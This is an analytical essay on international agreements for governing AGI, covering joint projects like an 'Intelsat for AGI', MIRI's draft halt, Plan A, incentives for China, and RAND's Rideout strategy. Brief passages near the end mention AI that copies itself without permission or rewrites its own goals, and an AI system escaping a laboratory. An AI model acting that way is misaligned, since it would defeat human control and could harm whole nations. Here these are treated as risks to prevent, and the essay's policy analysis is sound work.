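If states want AGI but fear a race, they could build it together. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium alongside a global cap on compute. The consortium would have a monopoly on the most advanced AI if it alone could exceed the cap.

MacAskill prefers a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. In Forethought's summary of this "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would run the project day to day and other members would influence a few decisions. Non-members would share widely in the benefits. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a coalition of democracies over an American government project, regulated private companies and a project led by the United Nations.

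China would be outside that coalition and might set up a rival one, as the Soviet Union did when it stayed out of Intelsat and founded Intersputnik in 1971. Two satellite networks could operate side by side, but two AGI projects would still be in a race if each side expected the winner to dominate the loser.

China would tolerate an American-led project only if it believed that receiving the benefits was nearly as good as leading, and that the members would leave its government alone. It might join a project with equal control, but the United States would then have to share its most valuable technology with its main rival. Even an equal project would need most of the checks that a halt requires, because each partner could run a secret project at home. A partner that left would keep what its engineers had learned.

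| Agreement | What states give up | Trigger | Checks needed | Penalty and exit | What keeps a rival in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use ban | One application | None | Mostly intelligence | Often none; easy to leave | It expects little from the banned use |
| Red line | Models with a listed capability | A test result | Shared tests | Lost markets; quick to leave | It thinks the capability endangers its owner |
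| Forethought's convention | A month of frontier development | An expert panel's decision | Proof that training has stopped | Loss of a seat; ends after a month | It values a say in the treaties |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Fast progress towards superintelligence until 2040 | A deal before superintelligence | Declared compute and limits on its use | Collapse restarts the race with more chips | It fears a rushed superintelligence |
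| MIRI draft | Large training runs and some research | Entry into force | Chip registers, inspectors and checks on researchers | Sanctions or attack; a year's notice and loss of large clusters | It fears losing control far more than it wants to win |
| Forethought's joint project | Some national control over AGI | Founding by the United States and its partners | Oversight of the project and a search for secret ones | Loss of influence; members keep their knowledge | It thinks sharing is nearly as good as leading |

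### What could persuade a rival to join

A state that does not fear AI enough to pause may still pause for a reward. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, treats distributing AI's benefits as one of the main tasks of global governance, alongside managing its risks. Those benefits could be enormous if forecasts of superintelligence are right. A footnote in Plan A has the world economy growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with strict limits on AI and robots.

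Whether such an offer works depends on why the rival wants AGI. Suppose two rivals each value winning the race at 10 units, have a one-in-three chance of winning, and get nothing if they lose. Racing is then worth about 3.3 units to each. For the first rival, 8 of the 10 units come from economic growth and 2 from power over other countries. For the second, 2 come from growth and 8 from power. A promise of 90% of the economic benefits is worth 7.2 units to the first rival, so it accepts, but only 1.8 to the second, so it races.

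The leader can't solve this by sharing more, because it can't give a rival dominance over itself. Fear of disaster can still change the second rival's choice. If racing also carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe in which that rival would lose 20 units, the value of racing falls to 1.0 and the offer of 1.8 becomes the better choice.

Chips are a more immediate reward. Under the MIRI draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another while outsiders could not. For China, this would largely end American restrictions on buying chips, though chipmaking machines would still need the approval of both council members. But delivered chips shorten the time a state needs to break out of an agreement. Renting out computing power or access to models would be safer, because the supplier can cut off a state that cheats. But China may value such access less, because it wants technology that foreigners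 can't withhold.

Security guarantees address a rival's fear of coming second. The leader could promise not to use AGI to attack the rival or overthrow its government. A note in Forethought's series argues that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government, and that countries outside it should therefore receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. These assurances are most believable while the rival can still defend itself. They would not satisfy a rival that wants dominance.

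### Objections to binding agreements

The MIRI draft cites attacks on Iraq and Iran as precedents for its clause on military action, but neither country had nuclear weapons. An American president would be much more reluctant to bomb a data centre in China, whatever the treaty allowed. China could also accuse the United States of inventing a violation, and each country could veto any finding against itself. The draft replies that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to act, and that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. The threat may deter a small country. Between nuclear powers, the more believable penalty is that the other side also resumes the race, which works only if both sides fear the race.

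MIRI mentions another option, in which each country could permanently switch off the other's chip clusters. This would avoid bombing, but each government would have to let its rival shut down computers that its own economy depended on.

A second objection is that other countries would continue developing AI. MIRI's writers estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. They propose denying chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. This could work for a while, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear plants. But export controls can't recall models that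 anyone can download, or prevent a discovery that lets developers use far fewer chips.

American critics also worry that a pause would help China catch up. A pause by the United States alone would do so, and MIRI's writers estimate the gain at around six months. Under a joint halt, China couldn't train larger models either. However, the draft acknowledges that America would give up its technological lead, since it could no longer use that lead to reach superintelligence first. For China, the concern is restrictions on chip research, which might look to Beijing like another Baruch Plan because they would make it harder for Huawei to overtake Nvidia. Permission to buy American chips would only partly make up for this.

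Finally, a body strong enough to stop superintelligence could abuse its power. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China control over everyone else's most advanced AI, and would have governments keep track of researchers. The draft argues that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might otherwise control a superintelligence. It also sets some limits: urgent changes to the rules expire after 30 days unless the council approves them, and members may not use enforcement as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. These limits protect the United States and China, which have vetoes, better than they protect countries without a seat on the council.

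Power could also become more concentrated within each country. The reader who questioned the politics of Plan A thinks a government convinced of the danger would take over its AI companies rather than leave such a technology in private hands. An American president would then directly control the country's most advanced AI, which might make China's leaders more nervous about American promises.

### Preparing for the race instead

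In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, RAND's David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) recommend a strategy that needs no agreement. The two authors start from the danger that states will race to AGI because they expect whoever gets there first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster and keep future leaders' options open, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

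The Rideout strategy could work without China signing anything or sharing any American belief. If both countries could survive coming second, each would have less reason to race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with two equal states and σ at 0.1, a state joins a pause once the cost of catastrophe reaches 1.59 if the winner's advantage is 1, but at only 0.29 if the advantage is halved to 0.5. The strategy could therefore make a later agreement easier, although it does not propose one.

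Defences against a rival's weapons offer much less protection against loss of control. An AI system that escaped from a Chinese or American laboratory could harm both countries, however well they had prepared for war with each other. MIRI's writers also argue that defence sometimes loses to attack, and give biological weapons as a possible example. A system for defeating Chinese weapons could also look to Beijing like preparation for an attack.

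The Rideout strategy conflicts with enforcement by sabotage. The MIRI draft would gather chips in known places partly so that other countries could disable them if their owner broke the rules. A government following the Rideout strategy would want its data centres to survive an attack.

### Which agreements suit both readings of China

If China mainly wants AI for its factories and public services, it could easily accept a ban on machines launching nuclear weapons, as well as red lines against AI that copies itself without permission or rewrites its own goals, since neither ability would help with those uses. If China were trying to reach AGI first, it could sign the same agreements, because it would want its AGI to obey orders and would want to keep control of its nuclear weapons as much as Washington does. Gao Wen's support for restrictions on systems that rewrite their goals suggests that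 at least some of Beijing's advisers would accept such red lines.

The first China might accept limits on automated AI research if its companies could still improve ordinary products. The second would be giving up one of its best chances of overtaking the United States, so it would probably refuse unless it was very afraid of an intelligence explosion.

China could promise to attend MacAskill's convention whether it was focused on adopting AI or pursuing AGI. A China focused on adoption might agree because it thought the experts would never declare an intelligence explosion, while one pursuing AGI would want to influence the treaties. It is less certain that China would stop work for the month in either case if the experts did declare one. A China focused on adoption might suddenly want AGI much more, and one pursuing AGI would have spent years preparing for that month.

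Plan A and the MIRI halt depend more on what China fears than on which reading is correct. Plan A would suit a government that wanted economic growth, but one that dismissed superintelligence as science fiction would see little reason to let foreigners monitor its data centres. The MIRI draft would leave such a government free to use existing models and develop specialised AI, but would block DeepSeek's next large model and restrict Huawei's chip research. A government determined to reach AGI would lose even more. It could still sign either agreement if it had come to believe that nobody, including China, could control a superintelligence.

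An American-led joint project would be difficult under either reading of China's aims. If China wanted AI for its economy, it might stay outside the project and accept the benefits while continuing to build its own models and chips. If it wanted to lead, it would compete with the project, as the Soviet Union did with Intelsat.
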